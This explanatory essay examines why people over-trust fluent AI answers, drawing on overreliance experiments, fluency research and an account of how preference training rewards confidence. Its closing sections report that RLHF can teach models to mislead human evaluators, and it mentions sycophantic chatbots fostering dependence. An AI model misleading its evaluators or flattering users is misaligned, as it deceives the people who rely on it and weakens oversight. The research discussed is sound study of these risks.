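# Over-trust in articulate AI: how fluent answers win belief, and what that does to thinking and to relationships

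## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

Over-trust in articulate AI is the tendency to believe an AI system's answer more than its accuracy warrants because the answer is fluent, confident and well organised. Suppose a man who has just started taking a blood thinner asks a chatbot whether he can use ibuprofen for his back. The reply, in tidy paragraphs with the right medical vocabulary, briefly explains how each drug works. It wrongly concludes that the combination is safe at ordinary doses, when the two together raise the risk of serious bleeding. He takes the tablets, because a correct reply would have read much the same and he could not tell from the wording that this one was wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list unsafe treatment after a wrong health suggestion among the near-term risks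 of chatbots, and argue that users can mistake a polished style for reliability.

The chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which word is likely to come next. The model builds an answer by repeating this prediction. Before release, developers train it further to produce answers that people rate highly, so its prose is usually fluent whether or not the content is correct.

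The wider worry is that articulate wording raises trust, which leads people to accept wrong answers and, with time, to depend on the system, and that this dependence weakens critical thinking. It also includes the claim that AI advice makes people less willing to mend their relationships after a conflict. *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (2025), an article on education, asserts most of this sequence without testing it: students accept answers because the tone is articulate and somewhat authoritative, come to trust the system uncritically, hand their thinking over to it and stop questioning what they read. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) makes the narrower claim that people are prone to overtrust AI output, especially when it looks authoritative or when time is short. The claim about relationships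 comes from separate work on chatbots that flatter their users, including *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025).

Each link needs its own evidence, because an experiment on one doesn't test the others. To show that wording raises trust, a researcher has to vary the wording and hold the accuracy fixed. To show that people accept wrong answers, a researcher has to give them wrong answers and record what they do. To show that thinking weakens, a researcher has to measure it, preferably after a period of use and with the tool switched off. To study relationships, a researcher can usefully compare people who received different advice about a quarrel. One link can also hold while another fails. For example, a man may lose his wish to apologise after one flattering conversation while his critical thinking stays as good as it was. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca,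 Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which reports the experiment writers usually cite for the whole worry, tested ways to stop people accepting wrong suggestions, and those suggestions were lists of ingredients with figures beside them.

### The terms and where they come from

Articulation is how fluent, organised, detailed and confident in tone an answer is, whether or not it is correct. Trust is a person's belief that a source is competent and honest, and researchers usually measure it with ratings. Reliance is whether the person follows the source's advice. Over-trust is trusting a source more than its accuracy warrants. Overreliance is following AI advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. The man with the bad back over-trusted the chatbot when he believed it was a sound authority on drug interactions, and he overrelied on it when he swallowed the tablets.

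Dependence is a lasting habit of turning to AI, or doing worse without it. Ibrahim and colleagues call it overdependence and distinguish it from overreliance. They define overreliance as a failure of judgment in one instance, and overdependence as a pattern of substituting the system for one's own judgment and learning. Someone who consults a chatbot every day but checks each answer may depend on it without overrelying, while someone who asks once and acts on a wrong answer has overrelied without being dependent.

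Much of this vocabulary comes from research on automation in cockpits, ships and factories. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described "misuse" of automation, meaning overreliance on it, and "disuse", meaning the rejection of automation that would have helped. Lee and See reviewed the field in *Trust in automation* (2004) and opened with cases of both. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take manual control as it crashed an Airbus A320. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, refused to use automated controllers. Later experiments with computer advisers had similarly divided results. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) summarise these as "algorithm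 aversion", where people trust a computer less than would be rational, and "algorithm appreciation", where they trust it too much. The older work supplies the concepts, but it studied machines that don't write prose, so it has little bearing on the effect of wording.

### Why ratings and behaviour come apart

Lee and See defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", because workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own ability also affect whether people rely on the agent. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who may distrust an adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option, or may trust the adviser in general but turn down one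 recommendation.

Jones and colleagues found a large gap of this sort. In their first experiment, undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with a chatbot instructed to argue for an assigned answer. For one group of 37 students, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students saw the correct answer after every conversation. The fifth question was one of those the student had been least sure about, and the chatbot argued against whatever the student had chosen. Students followed its advice 61% of the time, but in a survey at the end they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7.

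The choice of question probably explains part of the gap between ratings and behaviour. A student with little faith in the chatbot may have had even less in their own guess about probability, and no money depended on the answer. The same gap can appear outside the laboratory, since people tend to ask about things they are unsure of. Convenience can also create it. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said that AI invents facts, reasons shallowly and is bad at mathematics, but they still relied on it heavily. One said it was the only option for someone stuck at 2 AM.

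Trust ratings are still somewhat useful for predicting whether people follow AI advice. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI help, people who trusted the system more followed its recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, so differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the differences in how far people followed the advice. Those with lower trust were more likely to use the underlying evidence. Buçinca and colleagues measured trust with a single statement that participants rated from 1 to 5, and the ratings rose with acceptance of wrong suggestions on one part of the task but not on the decision as a whole. After reviewing 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, concluded that trust ratings cannot be used to tell whether people rely on AI appropriately. So an experiment in which better wording raises trust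 ratings has not yet shown that better wording makes people accept more wrong answers, which has to be measured directly.

Dual-process theory is one explanation of why people follow advice they have not examined. It divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind that relies on rules of thumb (System 1) and a slow, deliberate kind that works through reasons (System 2). Slow thinking takes effort, so people use it sparingly. They mostly do well enough without it, because quick pattern recognition is a large part of what experts have learned. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people seldom weigh each AI suggestion and its explanation, and instead follow or ignore the system based on a general impression of its competence. An explanation may then make people more likely to accept a suggestion simply by being there. On this view, the man with the blood thinner took the vocabulary and tidy paragraphs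 as signs of competence and never asked whether the pharmacology was right. Slow thinking might not have helped him, though, because without some knowledge of drugs he could have read the reply carefully and found nothing wrong with it.

### Counting overreliance

Most experiments turn these ideas into numbers by giving people a series of questions with known answers and letting the AI suggestions be wrong on some of them. Two ratios follow:

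overreliance = wrong suggestions accepted ÷ wrong suggestions shown

underreliance = right suggestions rejected ÷ right suggestions shown

Suppose there are 100 questions, each with one right answer. The AI gets 75 right, and the person would get 50 right alone. With the AI's help, the person does the following.

| | Suggestions shown | Accepted | Rejected | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
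| AI right | 75 | 70 | 5 | 70 |
| AI wrong | 25 | 16 | 9 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 86 | 14 | 74 |

Overreliance is 16 ÷ 25, or 64%. Underreliance is 5 ÷ 75, or about 7%. The person gets 70 + 4 = 74 answers right, 24 more than they would have alone. If they had accepted every suggestion without reading it, overreliance would have been 100% and accuracy 75%, one point higher.

Overreliance can therefore be high even when the AI's help improves accuracy overall. The ratio covers only the wrong suggestions and ignores how rare they are and how the person would have done unaided. Accuracy, in turn, gives every mistake the same weight, though one accepted error about a blood thinner could outweigh many small gains. Whether a person who cannot tell good suggestions from bad should simply follow the better source is a separate question. Schemmer and colleagues set a stricter standard, calling reliance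 appropriate only where the person with AI advice does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. The person in the example just misses this standard, with 74 against the AI's 75. To meet it, they would have to reject a few more of the wrong suggestions and answer those questions correctly, without rejecting more of the right ones.

Schemmer and colleagues also use a stricter definition of overreliance, which counts only the cases that the person would have got right alone. Participants first answer without help, then see the AI's suggestion, then give a final answer. Overreliance means that the first answer was right, the suggestion was wrong and the person switched:

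strict overreliance = right first answers given up for a wrong suggestion ÷ right first answers that met a wrong suggestion

The restriction exists because nobody can infer reliance when a person's first answer agrees with the AI's suggestion, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. The person may have followed the AI or just kept their own answer.

Suppose that, in this example, the person working alone would have correctly answered 10 of the 25 questions the AI gets wrong and 40 of the 75 it gets right. With the AI, they correctly answer only 4 of those 25. If all 4 are first answers that they kept, they gave up the other 6, and strict overreliance is 6 ÷ 10, or 60%. The percentage hardly changes, but the damage looks smaller, because 10 of the 16 wrong suggestions they accepted were on questions they would have missed anyway. They therefore lost 6 right answers by following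 the AI. On the other 75 questions they gained 30, which brings their total to 50 + 30 − 6, or 74.

Schemmer and colleagues had participants judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was wrong on half of the selected reviews. Participants who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation kept about 72% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, so their strict overreliance was about 28%. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched only 30% of the time. Underreliance was therefore the bigger problem, at least when the AI gave a one-line verdict rather than articulate prose.

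The broader definition has some merit. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes overreliance in the broad sense as a failure to verify, and a person who would have made the same mistake alone has still failed to check. The strict measure also affects the reliance it is meant to measure, because it requires people to answer before they see the AI's advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested answering first as one way to make people think harder about AI advice, and few people write down their own answer before they ask a chatbot. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the broad definition, ten the strict one, and two a third scheme, which sorts outcomes by whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the final decision. Overreliance figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

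## What did Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos find in 2021?

Buçinca and colleagues found that people caught more of an AI's mistakes when they had to wait for its advice, ask for it or answer before seeing it. But on the questions the AI got wrong, they still did worse than people who had no AI. Across all the questions, they did no better than people who got the advice straight away.

The idea of making people stop and think came from emergency medicine. Croskerry (2003), in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking*, blamed errors of thinking for most wrong diagnoses in emergency departments and argued that doctors could learn strategies for catching them. Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013), in *Cognitive debiasing 2*, described "forcing functions" of differing strictness. A hospital can remove concentrated potassium solutions from its wards so that nobody can give one by mistake,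 or it can only nudge staff towards the better choice. For them, a cognitive forcing function is a rule that makes the clinician stop and consider alternatives. Buçinca and colleagues used the term for anything that interrupts quick judgment at the moment of decision, such as a checklist or a diagnostic time-out.

The medical evidence for such devices is mixed. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, ran a randomised trial of a checklist that prompted doctors to ask, among other things, whether they were sure and what the worst case would be. Doctors who used it solved an average of 2.8 cases out of ten, against 3.1 for those who didn't. About three-quarters of the people who started either dropped out or gave unusable answers, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. In separate interviews, doctors said they liked the checklist and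 felt it made them more thoughtful. Staal, Hooftman, Gunput and colleagues (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, pooled 26 studies and estimated that reasoning tools of this general kind can slightly improve diagnosis.

### The meal task

The 199 participants were adults in the United States who took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Each earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work. The researchers recruited 260 people but excluded 12 who saw only designs that the paper doesn't cover, and 49 who, on more than 55% of the questions, chose to remove an ingredient that wasn't on the plate. The second exclusion seems reasonable, since those people got nothing right, but it means the results describe only people who were paying some attention.

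Each question showed a photograph of a meal. The participant had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with one that was low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour, choosing each ingredient from a list of about ten. Someone guessing at random would get the first choice right about 10% of the time and both right about 1%.

To decide which replacement was best, the researchers used a database of the molecules that give foods their flavour:

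flavour similarity = flavour molecules in both ingredients ÷ flavour molecules in either ingredient

score = 2 × similarity × carbohydrate reduction ÷ (similarity + carbohydrate reduction)

The second formula is a harmonic mean, which stays low unless both numbers are fairly high. A replacement that cut carbohydrate by 90% but had a flavour similarity of 10% would score 18%, while one with 50% on both would score 50%. Only the top-scoring replacement counted as correct. Few people could identify it from a photograph, which probably explains why participants without AI got both choices right only 17% of the time.

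The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control its mistakes. Participants answered two blocks of 13 questions. Each block used a different design and began with a practice question. On three of the other 12 questions in each block, the AI overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing the one with the second most, which contained little. For example, if the plate held salmon, rice and green beans, the AI would list the salmon and beans, miss the rice, and suggest a substitute for the beans. Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could see that the rice was missing, but the man with the blood thinner had no such clue.

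The paper compares six conditions:

| Condition | What the participant saw |
|---|---|
| No AI | The photograph and the two lists of choices |
| Explanation | Also the ingredients the AI had recognised and its top four replacements, with carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity beside each |
| Uncertainty | The same, plus the AI's percentage confidence whenever it was unsure |
| On demand | The suggestion and explanation only after clicking a button |
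| Update | The suggestion and explanation only after giving a first answer, which the participant could then change |
| Wait | The suggestion and explanation after 30 seconds of a message that the AI was processing the image |

The explanation and uncertainty conditions represent ordinary explained advice, and the last three are the forcing designs. Most of the analysis pools the conditions into these two groups.

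### Results when the AI was wrong, and overall

| | No AI | Ordinary explained advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: participant removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: participant removed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: participant got both choices right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| AI wrong: participant followed the AI on both choices | – | 30% | 26% |
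| All questions: participant removed the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All questions: participant got both choices right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

The no-AI group answered the same questions, so its score is a rough measure of what the others could have managed alone. Out of every 100 questions on which the AI was wrong, people without it removed the right ingredient on 49, people with ordinary explained advice on 8, and people with forcing on 27. Ordinary advice therefore led to about 41 fewer right answers, and forcing cut that shortfall by nearly half, to about 22. The improvement from 8% to 27% and the fall in accepted wrong ingredients from 64% to 48% were both statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce gaps so large.

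On the full two-part decision, the fall in overreliance from 30% to 26% could have been chance. To count as overrelying, a participant had to take both the AI's wrong ingredient and its first-choice replacement. Many took the wrong ingredient but picked a different replacement, and the researchers counted these as the participants' own errors, although they had followed the AI on the part it got wrong. The choice of ingredient is therefore the better test of whether people caught the AI's mistake. Still, the paper's main claim that forcing "significantly reduced overreliance" holds for only one of the two choices participants made.

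Buçinca and colleagues had also predicted that forcing would improve overall accuracy, but it didn't. The AI was right three times out of four, so a gain on the remaining quarter adds little to the total, and forcing may have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. In those cases, people removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time with ordinary advice and about 67% with forcing, though these are rough estimates from rounded averages and the gap could be chance. Still, it's plausible that people who become warier of bad advice also reject some good advice.

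The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so designers can't use the experiment to choose among them. The pooled result is also harder to interpret because people in the on-demand design saw the AI's suggestion only if they pressed a button. Those who never pressed it could match a wrong suggestion only by coincidence, which may account for some of the fall in overreliance.

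### Did people start weighing the explanations?

Designers of explainable AI hope that people will read the reasons for a suggestion and reject it when the reasons are bad. Buçinca and colleagues doubted this because they thought people go by a general impression of the AI's competence. They also claimed, based on earlier work, that the mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression. *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an experiment from the University of Washington and Microsoft in which adding explanations could make people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was correct.

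The meal experiment could not test the idea that explanations signal competence, because everyone who saw the AI's suggestions also saw the figures explaining them. The results fit the broader theory, since people noticed more errors when something interrupted them. But they could have noticed the missing rice by looking harder at the photograph, without giving the AI's figures any more thought.

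The figures could not have helped them much. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that cognitive forcing still gives people an explanation only of the machine's own recommendation, with nothing about the alternatives. In the salmon and rice example, covering the alternatives would mean giving detailed information on four substitutes for the beans.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) suggests instead that forcing may have worked by making the task harder. On this account, people use explanations more when a task is hard enough for the explanation to save them effort. The participants' ratings give this little support. They rated the task's difficulty at 2.84 out of 5 with forcing and 2.86 with ordinary advice, though they may not have counted a 30-second wait as difficulty.

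In a 2022 post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, Jessica Hullman doubted whether forcing functions were an interesting solution. Hullman's first reaction to such studies was disappointment that "all you have to do is interrupt people", but this then seemed unfair, because the problems are important and an interruption may do more than cleverer remedies. In a later comment, Hullman proposed using forcing as a baseline, so that researchers could measure how much attention alone achieves and then test whether a new kind of explanation achieves more. This seems right for the meal experiment, where the wait condition was little more than an interruption. For a claim that a redesigned explanation reduces overreliance, the natural comparison is the old explanation after a 30-second pause.

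### Who disliked forcing, and who gained from it

According to the paper's abstract, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The comparisons between groups only partly support this. Participants rated the system as significantly more complex with forcing (2.95 out of 5 against 2.64). They also trusted it slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use it often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was significant. They preferred either form of AI help to none.

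The other evidence for the trade-off is correlational. When the AI was wrong, participants who trusted and liked the system more did worse, and those who found the task harder were more likely to remove the right ingredient. When the AI was right, those who found the task harder did worse. These correlations don't show that forcing made people dislike the system. Someone who trusts an AI will tend to accept its wrong answers whichever design they use, and that alone would link high trust to poor results on those questions. Communications of the ACM reported that participants disliked the interventions, a stronger claim than the group averages support.

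The researchers also tested whether forcing helped everyone equally. They used four questions from a standard questionnaire to measure need for cognition, the trait of enjoying effortful thinking, and split participants at the median score. Earlier research had found that people high in the trait look for more information and process it more deeply, while people low in it rely more on surface cues such as the authority of a source or the look of a presentation. In the meal task, high scorers got both choices right 44% of the time, compared with 23% for low scorers.

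Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos conclude that forcing mainly benefited the high scorers. When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly raised high scorers' rate of getting both choices right, from 2% to 11%. Low scorers' rate rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. A significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in the other do not show that the gains differ. That requires a direct test of the difference, which the paper does not report. Going by the published margins of error, the difference could well be chance. On the choice of ingredient, both groups improved significantly and by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers.

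High scorers were also more likely to accept the AI's wrong ingredient under ordinary advice, at 77% compared with 50% of low scorers. Low scorers were no better at spotting the error, but they more often removed some other wrong ingredient, which the researchers did not count as following the AI. Only high scorers trusted and liked the system significantly less with forcing. Low scorers rated their trust at 3.93 under both kinds of design, so Buçinca and colleagues suggest they might accept stricter forcing. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) points out that earlier studies of the trait used simulated AI systems and only one or two kinds of explanation, so its role with real systems is even less certain.

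### Later citations and later experiments

A later short review, *Systematic research is needed on the potential effects of lifelong technology experience*, cites the experiment in a passage on how experience with technology affects decision-making, although Buçinca and colleagues did not study experience with technology. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) credit the experiment with showing that people overrely less when they must consider why a suggestion might be wrong, but none of its three forcing designs asked participants to do that.

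The experiment is even less relevant to most of the wider concerns about articulate AI. Participants did not converse with the system, and the researchers did not vary how fluent or confident its wording was. Nobody received the same suggestions from a human adviser, so the results don't show whether people trust an AI more than a person. A single 15-minute session can't reveal lasting dependence, and the researchers did not measure critical-thinking skill before or after it. They also did not ask about participants' willingness to help others or repair a relationship.

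No one appears to have directly replicated the meal experiment. This is common in the field, according to Collins (2025) in *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*. Collins had read hundreds of the field's experimental papers and found openly available data for fewer than one in ten. Many of the experiments also depend on custom software that other researchers would have to rebuild. Collins is suspicious of any single result in the field until independent teams have repeated it. By that standard, the 2021 finding deserves only moderate confidence.

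Researchers have adapted the forcing designs to other tasks, with uneven results. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), participants wrote responses with help from an AI that sometimes made things up. One design, modelled on the update condition, had them write their own response before they saw the AI's. Forcing did not stop the AI's inventions from lowering the quality of the writing, and people relied on the AI more when they did not have to write first. That could mean only that forcing reduced reliance while it was in place. The researchers suspect a rebound, in which people tired by the extra work rely more on the AI once that work ends.

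The experiment by Ghosh and colleagues is closer to everyday use of a chatbot. They gave 214 people writing tasks in which the AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another answered what-if questions about how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a control group did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental load. Asking both kinds of question seemed to bring no further benefit and may have done harm. Need for cognition may matter less here than the 2021 paper suggests, since the type of question affected overreliance more than participants' thinking habits did. In separate interviews, however, 12 people who tried both kinds of question found the what-if questions more helpful.

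## Why does fluent text seem true, and why do language models write it?

People judge whether a statement is true partly by how easy it is to take in, which psychologists call processing fluency. Clear print, familiar words and having seen the claim before all increase fluency, but a false claim can have all three. Language models can write fluent, confident prose even when they lack the facts. Learning to predict text gives them far more practice with grammar than with any obscure fact, and the people who rate their answers during training tend to prefer confident ones.

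### Repetition, colour and rhyme

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave college students 60 plausible statements about subjects such as politics, sports and the arts. Few students would have known which were true. They rated their belief in each statement from 1 to 7, then rated further lists two and four weeks later. Twenty statements appeared on all three lists, and their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7. Ratings rose for both true and false statements. Ratings of the statements that appeared only once stayed level.

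Henkel and Mattson later found this effect even after telling participants that the source was unreliable, and Fazio and colleagues found it for claims as implausible as the earth being a perfect square.

Repetition could persuade people for reasons other than making a claim easier to process. For example, someone who half-remembers a claim may think a second source has confirmed it. To test ease separately, Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, changed only the colour of the lettering. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true no more often than chance, and the easier ones significantly more often than chance.

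The effect was small, at 0.13 standard deviations, which would move an average statement from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. In 2010, Dechêne and colleagues pooled the experiments on repetition and found an effect of 0.49, enough to move the same statement to about the 69th. Legibility alone therefore has a weak influence on belief, at least for single sentences about geography.

Lettering is also very different from prose style. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) tested something closer to style by varying the wording. Their participants rated unfamiliar sayings that rhymed, such as "woes unite foes", as more accurate than versions with the same meaning that didn't, such as "woes unite enemies". The advantage shrank when the experimenters asked people to separate what a saying claimed from how it sounded.

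Writing that sounds learned can be harder to read. When Oppenheimer (2006) replaced ordinary words in essays with longer synonyms, readers found the essays harder to follow and thought the writers less intelligent. Yet an AI answer full of medical terms may seem more authoritative than a plain one even if it is harder to read. Being articulate includes both reading easily and sounding learned, so processing fluency can explain only part of its appeal.

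People also mistake ease for truth when the ease comes from something irrelevant. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, list visual contrast, handwriting, print fonts, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent among the things that affect how easily people process information. The usual explanation is that people notice the feeling of ease but not its cause, and attribute the feeling to the content.

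Recent experiments with video fit this account only in part. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, showed an educational video about viruses to more than 1,000 Americans across three experiments. Overlaying a ghostly second image made the video harder to process and less credible. Flaws left by deepfake software, which generates artificial faces and voices, also lowered credibility, but viewers rated those videos as no harder to process. They may have suspected a fake. Viewers rated credibility by how authentic, accurate and believable the message seemed, so someone who noticed an artificial face could give a lower rating without doubting the information about viruses.

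### The smooth lecturer

In 1973 Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor to lecture to psychiatrists, psychologists and other educators as "Dr Myron L. Fox", an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. They coached him to deliver contradictions, invented words and irrelevant remarks with warmth and humour. Most of the audience rated the lecture favourably. But no comparison group heard the same material from a dull speaker, so the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of delivery.

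Carpenter, Wilford, Kornell and Mullaney (2013), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, showed students a short video in which an instructor explained why calico cats are nearly always female. Some students saw the instructor stand upright, look at the camera and speak smoothly without notes. Others saw the same instructor deliver the same script while slumping, looking away and reading haltingly from notes. Students who saw the smooth version expected to remember roughly half of the content, and those who saw the halting version expected about a quarter. When tested some minutes later, both groups remembered about a quarter.

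In a second experiment, the students could study a written script after the video. Those who had seen the smooth instructor didn't study for significantly less time, and the groups again learned about the same amount. So the false sense of learning did not make students careless, at least under these conditions. Students in both experiments rated the smooth instructor as better prepared and more effective. Toftness and colleagues (2018) also found that a fluent instructor raised students' confidence without improving their learning.

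These experiments are about people's sense of having learned something, which is different from believing a false claim. Both versions of the calico lecture were correct. The closest parallel is a chatbot user who reads a clear explanation, feels that they understand it, and finds the next day that they can't reproduce it.

### Why good prose used to be informative

People seem to learn from experience to treat fluency as a sign of truth, and they can learn the opposite. *When Fluency Signals Truth* reports that people's use of this cue depends on whether it has worked for them before. Unkelbach (2007) trained participants on statements where the easily read ones were mostly false. Afterwards, participants judged easily read statements true less often than hard-to-read ones, reversing the usual effect.

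For most of the history of writing, fluent text was some evidence that the writer knew the subject. A clear, well-organised account of a drug interaction took knowledge, hours of work and often an editor. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains this with signalling theory, which the economist Michael Spence developed for job markets and the biologist Amotz Zahavi for animals. In Spence's example, employers can see whether someone has a degree but can't directly observe ability. If getting a degree takes able people less effort than it takes others, mainly able people will think it worth getting, so a degree gives employers some evidence of ability.

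The general condition is:

cost to a good source < benefit of being believed < cost to a poor source

Suppose a writer would work up to five hours to be taken for an expert. Someone who knows the subject can write a polished article in three hours, while someone who doesn't needs twelve. Only the expert gains by writing one, so readers who trust polished articles will mostly be right. With a chatbot, both can produce one in ten minutes, so both gain by doing it, and readers can no longer tell them apart by their prose. Polish helps readers identify the expert only if it takes the non-expert longer, so it would be just as useless if writing were still slow but took both people the same time.

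Polished prose was only ever a rough guide to whether a writer knew the subject. Suppose half the writers on a subject know it well. Of these, 90% write polished prose, compared with 30% of the rest. Among 100 writers, 60 write polished prose, and 45 of those know the subject well. A reader who trusts a polished article is therefore right three times out of four. Once everyone's prose is polished, the reader is right half the time, which is no better than ignoring the prose.

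In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short jobs. Employers would pay considerably more for workers whose applications were tailored to the job before language models became available, but not afterwards. The researchers then used a model of the market to simulate hiring if written applications carried no information about ability. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often than before language models arrived, and the least able fifth 14% more often.

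The Freelancer.com employers stopped paying for polish once it became easy to produce, which counts against the idea that readers will trust it indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues argue that many readers do keep trusting it, and call this the "Fluency Trap". In their study, 81 people read summaries that were either accurate or fabricated. When nothing indicated which claims had support, readers rated the fabricated summaries 6.28 on average and the accurate ones 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance. They evidently couldn't tell the two apart. But this comparison included no clumsily written summaries, so it doesn't show that fluency misled them, and they may just have lacked the knowledge to check.

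Employers who hire frequently learn whether people who wrote good applications went on to do good work. Chatbot users get much less of this feedback, because many wrong answers are never discovered. Differences in polish between human writers may also still reflect care or skill slightly, but a chatbot writes its right and wrong answers in much the same style.

### How prediction produces fluency

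During training, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training program adjusts the model to give more probability to the word that actually came next. Nearly every sentence in the training text helps the model learn grammar, tone and how explanations are usually structured, but a particular fact may appear in only a few sentences or in none.

A language model completing the sentence "The novelist was born on 14" will have learned from millions of examples that a month probably comes next. If it has not learned which month, it may spread its probability over all twelve and then pick one. The finished sentence reads equally well with March or October, and the reader doesn't see the probabilities that showed the model was uncertain.

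Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this into a statistical argument. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could use to work them out. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they argue, a model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The estimate assumes that the model always gives a birthday when asked. A model can avoid these errors by saying it doesn't know, so later training can do a lot to reduce them.

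### How preference training rewards confidence

Later training often uses human preferences. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. From many such choices, developers train a second program, called a reward model, to give each answer a score, r. The standard formula links the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the probability rises towards 100% as A's lead grows. Developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores. The procedure includes no fact-checking unless the raters do it.

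Suppose raters compare two replies about ibuprofen and blood thinners. Reply A is confident but wrong, and reply B is correct but hesitant. Raters give A 1.5 more points than B for its confident tone. A rater who spots the error takes 3 points off A, which puts it 1.5 points behind B.

| | A's lead | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Rater misses the error | 1.5 | 82% |
| Rater spots the error | −1.5 | 18% |
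| 30% of raters spot it | | 63% |

The last figure is 0.7 × 82% + 0.3 × 18%. A reward model that fits these choices exactly would score the wrong answer about 0.52 higher than the right one. With these numbers, most choices would favor the right answer only if more than half the raters spotted the error.

Training can exaggerate such a majority. In a common version of the method, an optimally trained model's odds of writing A instead of B are its original odds multiplied by exp((r_A − r_B)/β), where β sets how closely the model must stay to its earlier behaviour. If both replies were equally likely at first and β is 1, the model writes A 63% of the time, as often as raters chose it. If β is 0.1, the odds of writing A rise to about 180 to 1. Real training seldom reaches this limit, but it can still turn a modest preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model.

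Tone also has an advantage over accuracy because raters can see it in every comparison. They can reward a confident manner in replies about tax, history or medicine, and the reward model can learn to score confidence highly in all of them. Spotting an error about ibuprofen requires knowledge of ibuprofen, and training on that judgment does little to help the reward model score replies about tax.

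In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that the human raters behind preference datasets used in training were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) instructed language models to write more or less assertively, then asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. Compared with expert annotators, the crowdworkers missed more factual errors when an answer was assertive. They also gave factual accuracy too little weight in their overall preferences. The paper offers only preliminary evidence that training on such preferences makes models more assertive.

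Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effects of this kind of preference training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or solved a programming problem. Preference training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 points on the programming problems.

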